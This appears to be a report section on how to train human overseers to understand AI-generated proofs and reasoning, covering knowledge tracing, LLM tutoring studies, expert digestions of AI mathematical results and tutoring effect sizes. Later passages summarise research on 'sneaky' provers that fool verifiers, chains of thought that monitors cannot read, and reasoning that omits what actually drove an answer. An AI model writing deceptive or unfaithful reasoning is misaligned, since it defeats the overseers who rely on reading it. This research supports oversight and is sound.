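Real approvals can be even weaker evidence than this, because most overseers don't toss a coin. If most of the work they see is sound, someone who doesn't understand it can approve nearly everything and usually be right. Suppose such a person approves 90% of sound work, the same as someone who understands it and slips 10% of the time. The ratio is then exactly 1, so a correct approval is no evidence of understanding. But the learning step still raises the estimate every time, so it would pass 0.95 after 18 correct approvals, and an employer who applied this method to approval logs could certify someone who had learned nothing.

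A correct rejection is much better evidence. If someone who doesn't understand the work rejects only 10% of flawed work, each correct rejection multiplies the odds that the overseer understands by 9. Asking the overseer to locate the flaw can give even stronger evidence. Someone guessing which one of twenty lines is faulty has a 5% chance of being right, so a right answer multiplies the odds by 18. A trainer who wants to know what an overseer understands should therefore include flawed work and ask where the flaw is.

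The parameters also have to be compatible with each other. *Properties of the Bayesian Knowledge Tracing* shows mathematically that the method behaves as intended only within a certain range of values. For example, if the guess parameter is higher than $1-P(S)$, a right answer counts as evidence against the skill.

### When nobody has a skill map

Some of the method's limits are fairly easy to manage. It doesn't account for forgetting, so a skill that an overseer last used a year ago keeps its old estimate, but a trainer can test the skill again. The method also needs values for its four parameters. Corbett and colleagues estimated these for each rule from a representative group of students who had already worked through the course. An employer with six overseers has no such group and would have to start with rough guesses.

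The more serious limit is that someone has to list the skills in advance. In *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, a survey of tutoring with language models, Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) warn that a wrong or overly coarse list produces estimates that are consistent with each other but educationally wrong. For example, if one entry is "understands the proof", an overseer can score well on it by answering easy questions about the introduction.

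Novel AI reasoning comes with no skill map. A Lean proof records which theorems depend on which, but people may need to learn them in a different order from the logical one. American schools followed the logical order in the "New Math" of the 1950s, when academics rebuilt the curriculum on set theory and number theory, the foundations that universities used to organise the subject. Nathan and colleagues say the programme failed because its designers gave little thought to how pupils learn.

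In September 2026, Steiner and Hochweber tested language models on something close to drawing the map. They used four topics from Swiss school mathematics, with a total of 23 tasks and 50 possible knowledge states. They gave six models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the tasks and a list of the ones a learner had mastered, and asked them to name every task the learner was ready for next.

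| What the model received | Exactly right |
|---|---|
| Task descriptions only | 61.3% |
| Descriptions, with an instruction to work out the prerequisites first | 62.8% |
| Descriptions and the prerequisite map | 96.3% |
| Descriptions and a list of all possible knowledge states | 98.2% |

So the models could use a map but couldn't reliably reconstruct one. On tasks about the slope of a line, asking them to work out the prerequisites first lowered accuracy from 36% to 26%. Some of their "errors" may have been sensible alternatives to the order in the Swiss curriculum. But this was school mathematics, which textbooks have covered many times, and a new proof would presumably be harder to map. Once there is a map, an ordinary program can compute the outer fringe exactly, so a language model isn't needed for that step.

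A trainer can still make a partial map of the prerequisite skills. Most new arguments use a good deal of old material, and experts can list and test the skills that part requires. For the new part, the trainer can treat any proposed map as a guess and check it against test results. If several people pass the test for a later skill but fail the one for its supposed prerequisite, and chance is unlikely to explain it, the earlier skill probably isn't a prerequisite.

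### What language models can infer from a conversation

Bayesian knowledge tracing needs answers that someone has marked right or wrong. Overseers are more likely to ask questions and explain their thinking in ordinary language, and a language model could turn these questions and explanations into evidence about what they know.

Models can do part of this well when people have done the preparatory work. In *A Theory of Adaptive Scaffolding for LLM-Based Pedagogical Agents*, Cohn, Rayala and colleagues used GPT-4o to score written science answers from 104 sixth-graders. On two of the three assessments, its scores agreed with the researchers' reference scores more closely than human scorers agreed with each other, and on the third the two levels of agreement were equal. But teachers and researchers had spent five years developing the curriculum, and had written the skill definitions and marking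 rules, which don't exist for a new AI proof.

The difficulty of the questions matters too. *Interpretable Difficulty-Aware Knowledge Tracing in Tutor-Student Dialogues* (2026) gives the example of a student with a fairly high estimated knowledge of 0.64 who gets the next question wrong because it is harder than the last. A tutor that ignored difficulty might conclude that the student knew less than they did. This is a problem for language model tutors, since language models are poor judges of what people find difficult.

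Even a good estimate of what a learner knows is useful only if the tutor acts on it. *Can Large Language Models Match Tutoring System Adaptivity?* (Borchers and Shou, 2025) found that Llama3-70B responded somewhat to student errors, but neither it nor GPT-4o consistently adapted its teaching to them. Those models are now old, but tutoring research still pays little attention to the problem. Of the 88 studies that Adak and colleagues coded, 20 had an explicit estimate of the learner's knowledge and 14 used it to choose what to do next. Only nine combined these with an explicit teaching policy and a measured result.

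*Hey Chat, Can You Teach Me?* (Tio, Sinha and Varakantham, 2026) splits tutoring between a language model and a small separate program. The model draws a prerequisite map from the learner's first question, talks with the learner and judges each reply. The program uses those judgements to choose the next topic. Students mastered the whole map more often and in fewer turns than they did with frontier models working alone. But the students were simulated, and they couldn't master a topic until they had mastered all its prerequisites on the tutor's own map, so the experiment could not have revealed errors in the map.

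Professionals can also tell the system what they know. Yang and Ma (2026), in *Capability-Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human–LLM Collaboration*, gave models a profile that divided subjects into a user's strong, mixed and weak areas. With a profile strong in computing, the models added cautions to 1 of 30 computing questions and to all 30 medical and legal ones. With a literature professor's profile, they added cautions to all 30 computing questions. This shows that models will follow a profile, but it doesn't show that the cautions help, because no people took part. An overseer who overrates their knowledge would also get too few cautions.

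### A measure of adaptivity that made tutoring worse

In October 2026, Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz tried to improve how well tutors adapt by measuring it and training them to score higher, but the tutoring got worse (*The learner who does not learn*, 2026).

They wrote 2,000 short descriptions of learners and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to plan five activities for each. For every activity, the model made five choices, such as how much support to give, from four options each. A table based on learning theory scored each choice from −1 to +1 for how well it suited the learner, and the plan's score was the average:

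$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{25}\sum_{a=1}^{5}\sum_{d=1}^{5} s_d(x_{a,d},\, c)$$

Here $x_{a,d}$ is the option chosen for decision $d$ in activity $a$, and $c$ is the learner's situation. The researchers then trained an open model, Qwen3-32B, on choices that maximised this score. On the 30 cases where Gemini had scored lowest, the average score rose from 0.05 to 0.42. But 31 trained educators, who didn't know which plans had changed, rated the new plans 3.03 out of 5 on average, down from 4.46 for Gemini's. Their ratings of eight unchanged plans stayed almost the same.

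The formula explains much of this. The learner's situation $c$ is the same for all five activities, and nothing in the sum connects one activity to the next. The best options for the first activity are therefore also the best for the other four, so the highest-scoring plan repeats one activity five times. The trained model produced such repetitive plans in every case, including 200 it hadn't seen in training. For one of the five decisions, the kind of thinking an activity should require, it chose repeated practice for all 200 learners. The score for that decision fell from 0.24 to 0.04, but gains on the other four decisions hid the loss.

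Repetition may not account for the whole drop in ratings. The trained model also described its activities in memorised stock phrases, whereas Gemini's descriptions had referred to the learner. The new plans that an educator criticised as monotonous averaged 2.2, and the rest averaged 3.2, still well below the original ratings. Before training, the educators rated the plans with the highest and lowest scores about the same, so the score was already a poor guide to their opinions. Nobody taught a real learner from any of the plans, so the effect on learning is unknown.

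An overseer's tutor could fail in the same way if its developers trained it on a score that treats the overseer's knowledge as fixed. Updating the score's estimate of that knowledge during the lessons may not be enough to fix this. When Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz rescored the plans assuming the learner progressed from one activity to the next, the best possible plan was usually no longer repetitive. But the trained model's repetitive plans still scored slightly higher than the original plans (0.34 versus 0.27).

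## Breaking AI reasoning into steps a person can follow

Once a trainer knows what an overseer can already do, someone has to break the AI's reasoning into steps that start from there. Mathematicians did this with several AI results in 2026. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is the best one to work through because anyone who knows school algebra can check its most surprising claim, but checking it doesn't show where the counterexample came from.

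### A counterexample that is easy to check

The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which take a list of complex numbers and return another list of the same length, using only addition and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant, calculated from its derivatives, measures how much the map stretches space near each point. Where the determinant isn't zero, nearby inputs have different outputs. According to the conjecture, usually traced to Ott-Heinrich Keller in 1939, if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, no two inputs share an output, however far apart they are.

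Other kinds of map can break this rule. If you wind tape around a pipe, the tape overlaps itself even though no short piece of it does. The conjecture was that polynomial maps with a constant nonzero determinant never do this.

On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, who later released the Riemann proof, announced a three-dimensional map that does:

$$F(x,y,z)=\begin{pmatrix}(1+xy)^3z+y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy)\\ y+3x(1+xy)^2z+3xy^2(4+3xy)\\ 2x-3x^2y-x^3z\end{pmatrix}$$

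He credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Anthropic's model Claude Fable with work that led to the map.

To see two inputs collide, start with $(0,0,-\tfrac14)$. Since $x$ and $y$ are zero, only the lone $z$ in the top line survives, and the output is $(-\tfrac14,0,0)$. Now take $(1,-\tfrac32,\tfrac{13}{2})$. Here $xy=-\tfrac32$, so $1+xy$ and $4+3xy$ both equal $-\tfrac12$, and the three lines give

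$$-\tfrac18\cdot\tfrac{13}{2}+\tfrac94\cdot\tfrac14=-\tfrac{13}{16}+\tfrac{9}{16}=-\tfrac14$$

$$-\tfrac32+\tfrac{39}{8}-\tfrac{27}{8}=0$$

$$2+\tfrac92-\tfrac{13}{2}=0$$

The output is the same. A third point, $(-1,\tfrac32,\tfrac{13}{2})$, also lands there.

Showing that the determinant is −2 everywhere takes longer but is routine. The day after the announcement, *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) confirmed both facts in Isabelle, a proof checker similar to Lean. It also extended the counterexample to every higher dimension by adding coordinates that the map leaves unchanged. The two-dimensional case is still open, as *Ramification divisors and twisted Nambu brackets of Keller maps* (2026) notes.

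So the conjecture is false, but the check doesn't explain why such a map exists, and a rough count makes its existence seem very unlikely. For a general map of degree seven in three variables, the determinant is a polynomial of degree up to 18, which has $\binom{21}{3}=1{,}330$ coefficients. For the determinant to be constant, 1,329 of these must vanish. The three polynomials have at most 120 coefficients each, so there are at most 360 numbers to adjust. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (2026) gives the degrees of the three polynomials as 7, 6 and 4. That leaves 679 equations and 239 coefficients, which is still far too many equations for a solution to be likely by chance.

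Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* quotes Columbia mathematician Andrew Blumberg, who compared AI's role to Moses coming down the mountain with a tablet that reads "Cancer can be cured."

### Tao's reconstruction

Other mathematicians soon found a geometric explanation. On 21 July Terence Tao posted his own version, *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), in which he uses little algebraic geometry and tries to leave as few unexplained coincidences as possible.

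He begins by splitting the goal. He looks for a set of inputs $X$ and a polynomial map on it with three properties:

- Inputs that are close together have different outputs.
- Some inputs that are far apart have the same output.
- Polynomial changes of variable turn $X$ into ordinary three-dimensional space and back.

Together these give a counterexample and explain why the coefficients vanish. If nearby inputs always have different outputs, the determinant is never zero. A polynomial in complex variables that is never zero has to be constant, so every coefficient except the constant term must vanish, and nobody has to solve 1,329 equations to show it.

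Tao then starts from something familiar, the multiplication of a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. (He writes them with two variables, but one is enough to see the coefficients.)

$$(at+b)(ct^2+dt+e)=ac\,t^3+(ad+bc)\,t^2+(ae+bd)\,t+be$$

This is a polynomial map from the five numbers $a,b,c,d,e$ to the four coefficients of the product. It already has collisions, meaning different inputs with the same output. A cubic with three different roots, such as $(t-1)(t-2)(t-3)$, splits into a linear and a quadratic factor in three ways, because any of the three roots can go with the linear factor.

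However, there are too many collisions. Multiplying the linear factor by 1.001 and dividing the quadratic by 1.001 leaves the product unchanged, so some inputs that are very close together also share an output. Tao removes these with one condition:

$$a^2e-abd+b^2c=1$$

The left-hand side is called the resultant and is zero exactly when the two factors share a root. Multiplying the linear factor by 1.001 and dividing the quadratic by the same number multiplies the resultant by 1.001, so only one scaling of each pair can satisfy the condition. The condition also keeps the root of the linear factor apart from the roots of the quadratic. If the product changes slightly, its roots move slightly, and it is still clear which root came from the linear factor. Nearby inputs now have different outputs, and there are still three ways to split a cubic.

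The inputs that satisfy this condition form a four-dimensional set, but polynomial changes of variable can't turn it into ordinary four-dimensional space. Tao therefore takes a three-dimensional slice, keeping only the products whose $t^2$ coefficient is 1:

$$ad+bc=1$$

The first two properties survive this, so only the shape of the slice is in question. When $a$ isn't zero, one can choose $b$ and $c$ freely and solve for the other two:

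$$d=\frac{1-bc}{a},\qquad e=\frac{1+abd-b^2c}{a^2}$$

When $a$ is zero, the two conditions reduce to $bc=1$ and $b^2c=1$, so $b=c=1$, and $d$ and $e$ are free. Every value of $a$ therefore leaves exactly two free numbers, as one would expect of ordinary three-dimensional space.

It remains to join the case $a=0$ to the others without dividing by zero. In Alpöge's coordinates, Tao's substitution is

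$$a=x,\qquad b=1+xy,\qquad c=1-\tfrac32xy-\tfrac12x^2z$$

With these choices, the divisions by $a$ and $a^2$ leave no remainder. For example, $d$ becomes the polynomial $\tfrac12y+\tfrac12xz+\tfrac32xy^2+\tfrac12x^2yz$. Polynomial formulas also recover $x$, $y$ and $z$ from the original five numbers, so the slice is algebraically equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space.

Alpöge's map turns out to be multiplication written in these coordinates. Its three lines are the constant term of the product, twice the $t$ coefficient, and twice the $t^3$ coefficient. The last is easy to confirm, since $2ac=2x(1-\tfrac32xy-\tfrac12x^2z)=2x-3x^2y-x^3z$. The three colliding points are the three ways of splitting $t^2-\tfrac14$, treated as a cubic whose $t^3$ coefficient happens to be zero:

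| Input $(x,y,z)$ | Linear factor | Quadratic factor |
|---|---|---|
| $(0,\,0,\,-\tfrac14)$ | $1$ | $t^2-\tfrac14$ |
| $(1,\,-\tfrac32,\,\tfrac{13}{2})$ | $t-\tfrac12$ | $t+\tfrac12$ |
| $(-1,\,\tfrac32,\,\tfrac{13}{2})$ | $-t-\tfrac12$ | $-t+\tfrac12$ |

Up to symmetry, Tao could have taken three kinds of slice. They correspond to expressions whose three roots are all different, all equal, or two equal and one different. Only the kind with exactly two equal roots turns into ordinary space. The calculation above proves that it does, but Tao writes that he doesn't have "a completely satisfactory geometric explanation" for it. Because he says so, readers know exactly which step to accept based on the calculation.

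### What carries over to other reasoning

Several of Tao's techniques would also help explain a long program or a research argument. Splitting the goal lets a reader check one property at a time and see which part of the argument establishes it. Adding conditions one at a time lets the reader see each failure just before the condition that fixes it. A trainer can then ask, for example, what goes wrong without the resultant condition. An overseer who answers that nearby inputs would collide again has understood what the condition is for.

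An explanation has to start from something its particular reader already knows. Tao handles the case $a=0$ with the notation of analysis, his own field, where an algebraist would use ideals. Other mathematicians reached maps of this kind from different starting points. *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) starts from the simple polynomial $x+x^2y$ and the question of whether its natural extension, $x+x^2y+x^3z$, could be one line of a counterexample. (The last line of Alpöge's map has this form after rescaling.) *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* recovers the map from a curve with a sharp point and its tangent lines. *An Explicit Characteristic-2 Counterexample to the Separable Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) uses the factors of a cubic and a resultant, as Tao does, but in a number system where 1 + 1 = 0. A trainer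 who knows the overseer's background could choose among such routes, although a new AI result will often have only one, or none.

It also helps to say what an explanation leaves out. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen use a scaling symmetry and two further conditions to explain why the map contains its particular products of $x$, $y$ and $z$. They say they can't explain the numbers in front of those products. But their introduction wrongly says that mathematicians have proved the two-dimensional case. A reader who rightly trusts the machine-checked result could still pick up this error from the paper.

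Nobody has tested how much readers learn from Tao's post. It shows that an outstanding mathematician could explain a short result to his own satisfaction within about a day, which is weak evidence about what an ordinary overseer would gain from reading it. Weinreich (2026), in *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics*, argues that Tao's digestion is "a report of AI-generated thoughts". That goes further than Tao's own disclosure that he discussed aspects of the problem with a chatbot and used it to confirm several calculations. Weinreich's more serious objection is that people understand an argument properly only by writing it up themselves, so reading someone else's digestion is no substitute. He offers no experiment, but if he is even partly right, trainers should leave some steps for the overseer to fill in. Finding $b$ and $c$ when $a$ is zero would be a good one, since it takes two lines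 and the whole construction depends on it.

### How experts rewrote other AI proofs

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than $n$, and in May 2026 an internal OpenAI model proved him wrong. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and colleagues, gives a shorter version of the proof. The proof constructs the points from number fields, which are number systems that extend the fractions. The model's argument used many different primes and had to keep another quantity small as the number of primes grew. After reading the argument, Will Sawin realised that a single prime, raised to a high enough power, would also work. The mathematicians call the model's argument "unnecessarily subtle" in retrospect.

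One of them, Timothy Gowers, suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. His rough formula is $2^k+t$, where $k$ is the length of the hints in bits and $t$ is the time the expert then takes. The term $2^k$ is there because an expert without hints could try every possible sequence of that length. For the unit distance proof, he lists three hints:

1. Look for a counterexample.
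2. Take the best known construction and generalise it.
3. Use number fields of higher and higher degree, while keeping the norms of the prime ideals below a fixed limit.

Gowers says he lacks the background in algebraic number theory to assess the proof in detail. He could explain where the first two hints lead but had to ask Sawin for the third, and Sawin thought even an expert would probably need more. The formula is informal, and Gowers lists several problems with it. But the hints are similar to those a tutor gives, and where someone needs the next one shows where their understanding stops.

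Tao wrote about this result as well. In *A digestion of unit distance constructions* (2026), he places it on a scale with Erdős's original construction, using two quantities: the number of primes $t$ and the degree $D$ of the number field, which measures how large an extension it is. Very roughly, and ignoring constants,

$$\log n\approx D\,t\log t,\qquad \text{number of unit distances}\approx n^{\,1+\frac{\log 2}{\log t}}$$

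Erdős kept $D$ fixed, so he needed more primes as the number of points grew, and the extra term in the exponent shrank towards zero. The OpenAI model kept $t$ fixed and let $D$ grow, so the extra term stayed the same size. Mathematicians later used another AI model, Mythos, to find a construction in which both grow. It gives a weaker result than OpenAI's but needs less algebraic number theory. Tao remarks that people could easily have discovered this construction first and then refined it into OpenAI's. It is a good intermediate step for a learner. Someone training overseers could likewise ask an AI for weaker, simpler versions of a result.

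Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) had a harder rewriting job in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three of $n$ numbers add up to zero, and all-pairs shortest paths asks for the shortest route between every two points in a network. For decades nobody had substantially beaten the textbook methods, which take about $n^2$ and $n^3$ steps. Claude found a way to lower the exponents slightly, to 1.9992 and 2.9995. It had been working on a cryptography question, in a session that produced 16 million tokens (pieces of words) with no human input.

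Alman and Vassilevska Williams avoid the language of tensors, which experts normally use, so that readers without that background can follow. They begin with Volker Strassen's well-known method for multiplying two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, then explain two later methods that build on it. A separate subsection explains the new idea, which is to skip any part of the calculation that contributes nothing to the entries the algorithm needs. They also replace one of Claude's steps with results specialists already knew. They had found slightly faster algorithms with Claude's help but left them out because they were much more complicated, so the paper proves a slightly weaker theorem with a simpler argument.

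Anthropic used an internal model to certify the main results in Lean after the writing was finished. This order makes sense because simplifying a proof can introduce mistakes that a check of the original would not catch.

In both cases, leading experts did the rewriting. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had already tried similar approaches without success, so they were unusually well prepared to see what was new. Few overseers could do this work, and there are not enough such experts to do it for every AI result.

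### Training models to write legible reasoning

Developers could instead train models to write reasoning that people can follow from the start. The best-known attempt is *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024). The team had found that training a model on school maths problems purely to get the right answers made its solutions harder to check, and people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when judging them.

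Their remedy was a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. Each round has three parts:

1. The researchers train the verifier to predict whether a solution is correct, using problems whose answers they know.
2. They train the prover in a "helpful" role, with rewards for correct solutions that the verifier rates highly.
3. They train the prover in a "sneaky" role, with rewards for wrong solutions that the verifier rates highly.

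The new solutions then go into the verifier's next round of training. The idea is that a small model, like a busy person, can only confirm clearly laid-out reasoning, and that training on the sneaky solutions stops it from approving whatever merely looks right. As training went on, people became more accurate at judging the helpful solutions, although the prover's training used no human judgements. However, the helpful prover gained only about half as much accuracy as a model trained for correct answers alone.

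The method needs problems with known answers, which an overseer of new research doesn't have. It also rewards solutions that are easy to check, and these may explain as little as Alpöge's formula does. People became worse at judging the sneaky solutions, so the same training can produce more convincing mistakes. Overseers need practice at finding errors in work that looks good, and a trainer could use these mistakes to provide it.

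Before it gives a solution, a reasoning model also writes a chain of thought, a working text that can be much longer than the solution. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero, which it had trained mainly with rewards for correct answers, wrote chains of thought that mixed languages and were hard to read. For its next model, R1, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the chains of thought more readable but performance slightly worse.

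Later that year, Arun Jose studied 14 models in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*. Most of them, though not Claude, wrote passages that neither people nor AI monitors could follow, and then gave readable answers. The illegible passages seemed to help the models answer correctly, because accuracy fell by 53% when a model could use only the legible parts. But among several attempts at the same question, the more legible ones were neither more nor less accurate. So it isn't clear how much performance a model would lose if developers trained it to stay readable.

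A readable chain of thought can also be incomplete. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the hint appeared in its chain of thought only about a quarter of the time. Newer models may behave differently, but overseers shouldn't assume that a clear chain of thought is complete.

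A chain of thought can also be too long for an overseer to read. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, Claude's 3SUM session would take about 800 hours, so someone has to shorten such a text before an overseer can use it. For the unit distance proof, OpenAI published a summary, *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Solution to the Unit Distance Problem*, in place of the original text. Even when shortened, a chain of thought can contain things that the finished proof leaves out. Alon and colleagues quote a passage suggesting that very complicated algebraic examples might break the conjecture and concluding, "Number fields deserve a closer look." This shows a learner how someone might have thought of the construction. Alon and colleagues also looked in the summary for why the model had chosen one family of number fields over a slightly simpler one, but found only a remark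 about possible "nuisances". Gowers adds that a good deal of the model's real thinking may lie behind each step it writes down.

### When polishing hides the hard parts

Making reasoning easier to read may sometimes make it harder to learn from. In his essay on mathematics and AI, Tao points out that the parts of a proof its human writer found difficult usually contain traces of that difficulty, such as an apologetic remark, an unusually careful lemma or a change of notation. He calls this "natural friction" and says it shows readers where to slow down. Typos and clumsy phrasing are "artificial friction", which readers don't need. A model that polishes a proof may remove both kinds, so that routine and difficult steps look equally easy.

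His evidence is his own experience. He reproduces a page from a 1991 paper by the mathematician Jean Bourgain, covered with notes by his "much younger (and very frustrated) self", and says that he came to understand how Bourgain thought by struggling through such papers. A gifted student who chose to persist may not be typical, and a reviewer with a deadline might give up. But smooth arguments seem more dangerous for overseers than for students. An overseer who reads one at an even pace will spend as much attention on the safe steps as on the one most likely to be wrong, and may end up overconfident.

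Tao leaves the difficult parts in his own account of the Jacobian map. He calls the solution $b=c=1$ a "key miracle" and says where his geometric understanding stops. Similarly, Alman and Vassilevska Williams mention their earlier failed attempts and warn that it isn't obvious at first that skipping parts of the calculation will save much.

A developer could ask a model to add warnings like these, but models are bad at predicting what people find difficult, so the warnings might appear in the wrong places. It would be safer to record where earlier readers stopped, asked a question or made a mistake, and to mark those steps for the next overseer.

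## How much tutoring teaches, and which kind to choose

Once someone has broken the AI's reasoning into steps, a trainer has to choose how to teach those steps and estimate how much improvement to expect. Researchers have measured the effects of tutoring in schools, universities and the armed forces for decades. The best-known result is far too high, but later results give a usable estimate and show which features of a tutor matter.

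### Bloom's two standard deviations

In 1984 the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom wrote that one-to-one tutoring could raise pupils' scores by two standard deviations, enough to take a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 98th. He called the search for an affordable method that worked equally well the "2 sigma problem", after the Greek letter used for standard deviation. Developers of tutoring software have quoted Bloom's figure ever since.

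Education Next's *Two-Sigma Tutoring* traces the claim to the dissertations of two of Bloom's doctoral students, Joanne Anania and Arthur Burke. For three weeks, they taught pupils in grades four, five and eight probability or map-making, topics chosen because the pupils didn't know them. On a test of that material, tutored pupils scored about two standard deviations higher than pupils in an ordinary class.

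But the tutored pupils also took a quiz after each unit, and those who fell short of a set score received corrections and took another quiz. According to Burke, they also had about an hour more teaching a week. A third group had the quizzes and corrections in a normal class, an arrangement called mastery learning, and scored about 1.1 standard deviations above the ordinary class. That leaves about 0.9 for the tutors, who also had special training. VanLehn, quoted on the blog Isegoria, adds that only one of the six experiments in the dissertations used one-to-one tutoring.

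Larger reviews found smaller effects. Education Next cites a 2020 meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others) in which tutoring had an average effect of 0.37 standard deviations. None of its 96 studies found an effect as large as two standard deviations. A 1982 meta-analysis found an average effect of 0.84 on tests the researchers wrote themselves, but only 0.27 on standardised tests.

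So an employer shouldn't expect any tutor to produce a gain of two standard deviations. The mastery group's result is more useful, because it suggests that about half of Bloom's effect came from testing people, correcting them and testing them again. Employers can do that for overseers without giving each one a personal tutor.

### One problem taught three ways

Software can tutor people far more cheaply than humans can. VanLehn (2012), in *Intelligent tutoring systems (ITS) for online learning*, sorts tutoring programs by how much work a learner does before the program responds. Take a physics problem in which a block slides down a frictionless slope at 30° to the horizontal, and the student has to find its acceleration. Only the part of gravity that acts along the slope matters, so

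$$a = g\sin 30^\circ = 9.8 \times 0.5 = 4.9\ \text{m/s}^2$$

Suppose a student uses the cosine by mistake and gets 8.5.

- With an answer-based tutor, the student works on paper and types in 8.5. The program marks it wrong and may give a hint, but the student has to search the whole solution for the mistake.
- With a step-based tutor, the student enters every step, such as the arrow for gravity and the equation for the forces. The equation $ma = mg\cos 30^\circ$ turns red as soon as the student enters it, and the student can ask what is wrong or what to do next.
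- With a substep-based tutor, the program also discusses the reasoning behind a step. It might ask which way gravity pulls, what angle that makes with the slope, and which side of the triangle therefore lies along the slope.

*Now that ITS are as effective as human tutors* (VanLehn, 2011) explains why people expected finer interaction to teach more. A wrong final answer could come from a mistake anywhere in a long chain of inferences, but a wrong substep comes from a short chain, which makes it easier for the student to find the mistake and for the tutor to give a useful hint.

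His 2011 review of the evidence compared each kind of tutoring with no tutoring:

| Kind of tutoring | Average effect size | Number of effects |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-based | 0.31 | 165 |
| Step-based | 0.76 | 28 |
| Substep-based | 0.40 | 26 |
| Human | 0.79 | 10 |

Step-based tutoring programs have more than twice the effect of answer-based ones, but human tutors do hardly any better than step-based programs. Direct comparisons gave similar results. Human tutors beat step-based programs by an average of 0.21 in ten comparisons, but the difference was statistically reliable in only three. Substep-based programs beat step-based ones by an average of 0.16 in eleven comparisons, and none of the differences was reliable.

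VanLehn concluded that more detailed interaction stops helping once a tutor responds to every step of a student's work, a pattern he calls the interaction plateau. LearnLab's *Interaction plateau* predicts that students doing physics homework will learn as much from Andes, a step-based program, as from a human tutor on call, and more than from WebAssign, which checks only the final answer. LearnLab's *Plateau study* describes a test in which students did equally well with expert human tutors, a program that holds a dialogue and a step-based program. Only the students who just read a text did significantly worse.

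The figure for substep-based tutoring is odd, because a substep-based tutor responds to steps too and so shouldn't teach only about half as much as a step-based one. Kulik and Fletcher (2016), in *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, attribute the low figure to the comparison groups. In several substep studies, the "untutored" students read text taken from the tutor's dialogues or watched recordings of other students' sessions, so they received many of the same explanations. When Kulik and Fletcher kept only comparisons with ordinary teaching, the average was 0.60 for step-based programs and 0.63 for substep-based ones. The second average comes from only nine studies, but the two are so close that the plateau looks more convincing than it did in VanLehn's table.

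The studies with unusual comparison groups suggest that a good written record of someone else's tutoring can teach much of what the tutoring did. In one set of physics experiments, however, dialogue with a tutor was clearly better than reading when novices studied material written for more advanced students. An overseer learning from an expert's account of an AI proof is often in the same position as those novices. A sensible trainer would give feedback on every step and save detailed dialogue for the steps where the overseer stays stuck.

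### The effect depends on the test

Kulik and Fletcher's main result is more favourable to tutoring programs than most. They searched about 550 reports and kept 50 controlled evaluations that compared an intelligent tutoring system with conventional teaching. The median effect was 0.66, and tutored students did better in 46 of the 50.

But the size of the effect depended heavily on who had written the test. These are the average effects for three overlapping sets of studies:

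| Studies | Tests written for the course or study | Standardised tests |
|---|---|---|
| All evaluations | 0.73 | 0.13 |
| School mathematics | 0.72 | 0.10 |
| Cognitive Tutor programs | 0.76 | 0.12 |

(Cognitive Tutor is a family of step-based programs, mostly for school mathematics, and the most widely used intelligent tutoring system.)

Kulik and Fletcher excluded evaluations whose tests reused questions from the lessons, so plain rehearsal can't explain why effects were larger on researchers' own tests than on standardised ones. A sceptic could still say that researchers write tests that favour their own programs. Kulik and Fletcher think that standardised tests often measure things the program never set out to teach. In one study of an early algebra tutor, the effect was 0.99 on problem-solving tests that matched the course and 0.36 on standardised multiple-choice tests. The studies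 with standardised tests also tended to be much larger and to take place in ordinary schools, so the test is probably not the only reason for their smaller effects.

Both columns are relevant to an overseer. If the work they must approve closely resembles what the tutor taught, they can reasonably hope for about 0.7. If it only belongs to the same general subject, 0.1 may be more accurate. AI systems and their methods change quickly, so an overseer who trained on last year's proofs or programs could move from the first case to the second without noticing.

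Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper, in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, found much less encouraging results for school mathematics. Across 26 reports, the average effect was between 0.01 and 0.09, depending on how it was calculated. The effect was larger in studies that lasted less than a school year, and smaller for low achievers than for pupils in general.

Kulik and Fletcher object that this review included programs that respond only to final answers, and studies whose groups differed widely before teaching began. Both criticisms are fair, but their own average effect for school mathematics studies that used only standardised tests was 0.10. The two reviews therefore give nearly the same estimate of how much tutoring programs raise scores on those tests.

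The largest trial in Kulik and Fletcher's review shows that results also depend on the teachers using the program. John Pane and colleagues tested Cognitive Tutor Algebra I in seven American states, with nearly 10,000 pupils in each of two years. In the first year, when teachers were new to the program, the effect was −0.06, which was not statistically different from zero. In the second year, it was 0.20.

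A much smaller study of a geometry tutor suggests why experience helps. The program raised scores by 0.96 standard deviations in the class of a teacher who had used it before, and lowered them by 0.23 with two teachers who were new to it. The new teachers marked papers while their pupils worked at the computers. The experienced teacher walked around, helped pupils who were stuck and gave the others harder questions. The comparison involves only three teachers, but an employer who buys a tutoring program for overseers should probably assign someone to work with trainees as the experienced teacher did, and shouldn't judge the program by its first group.

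### How much learners keep

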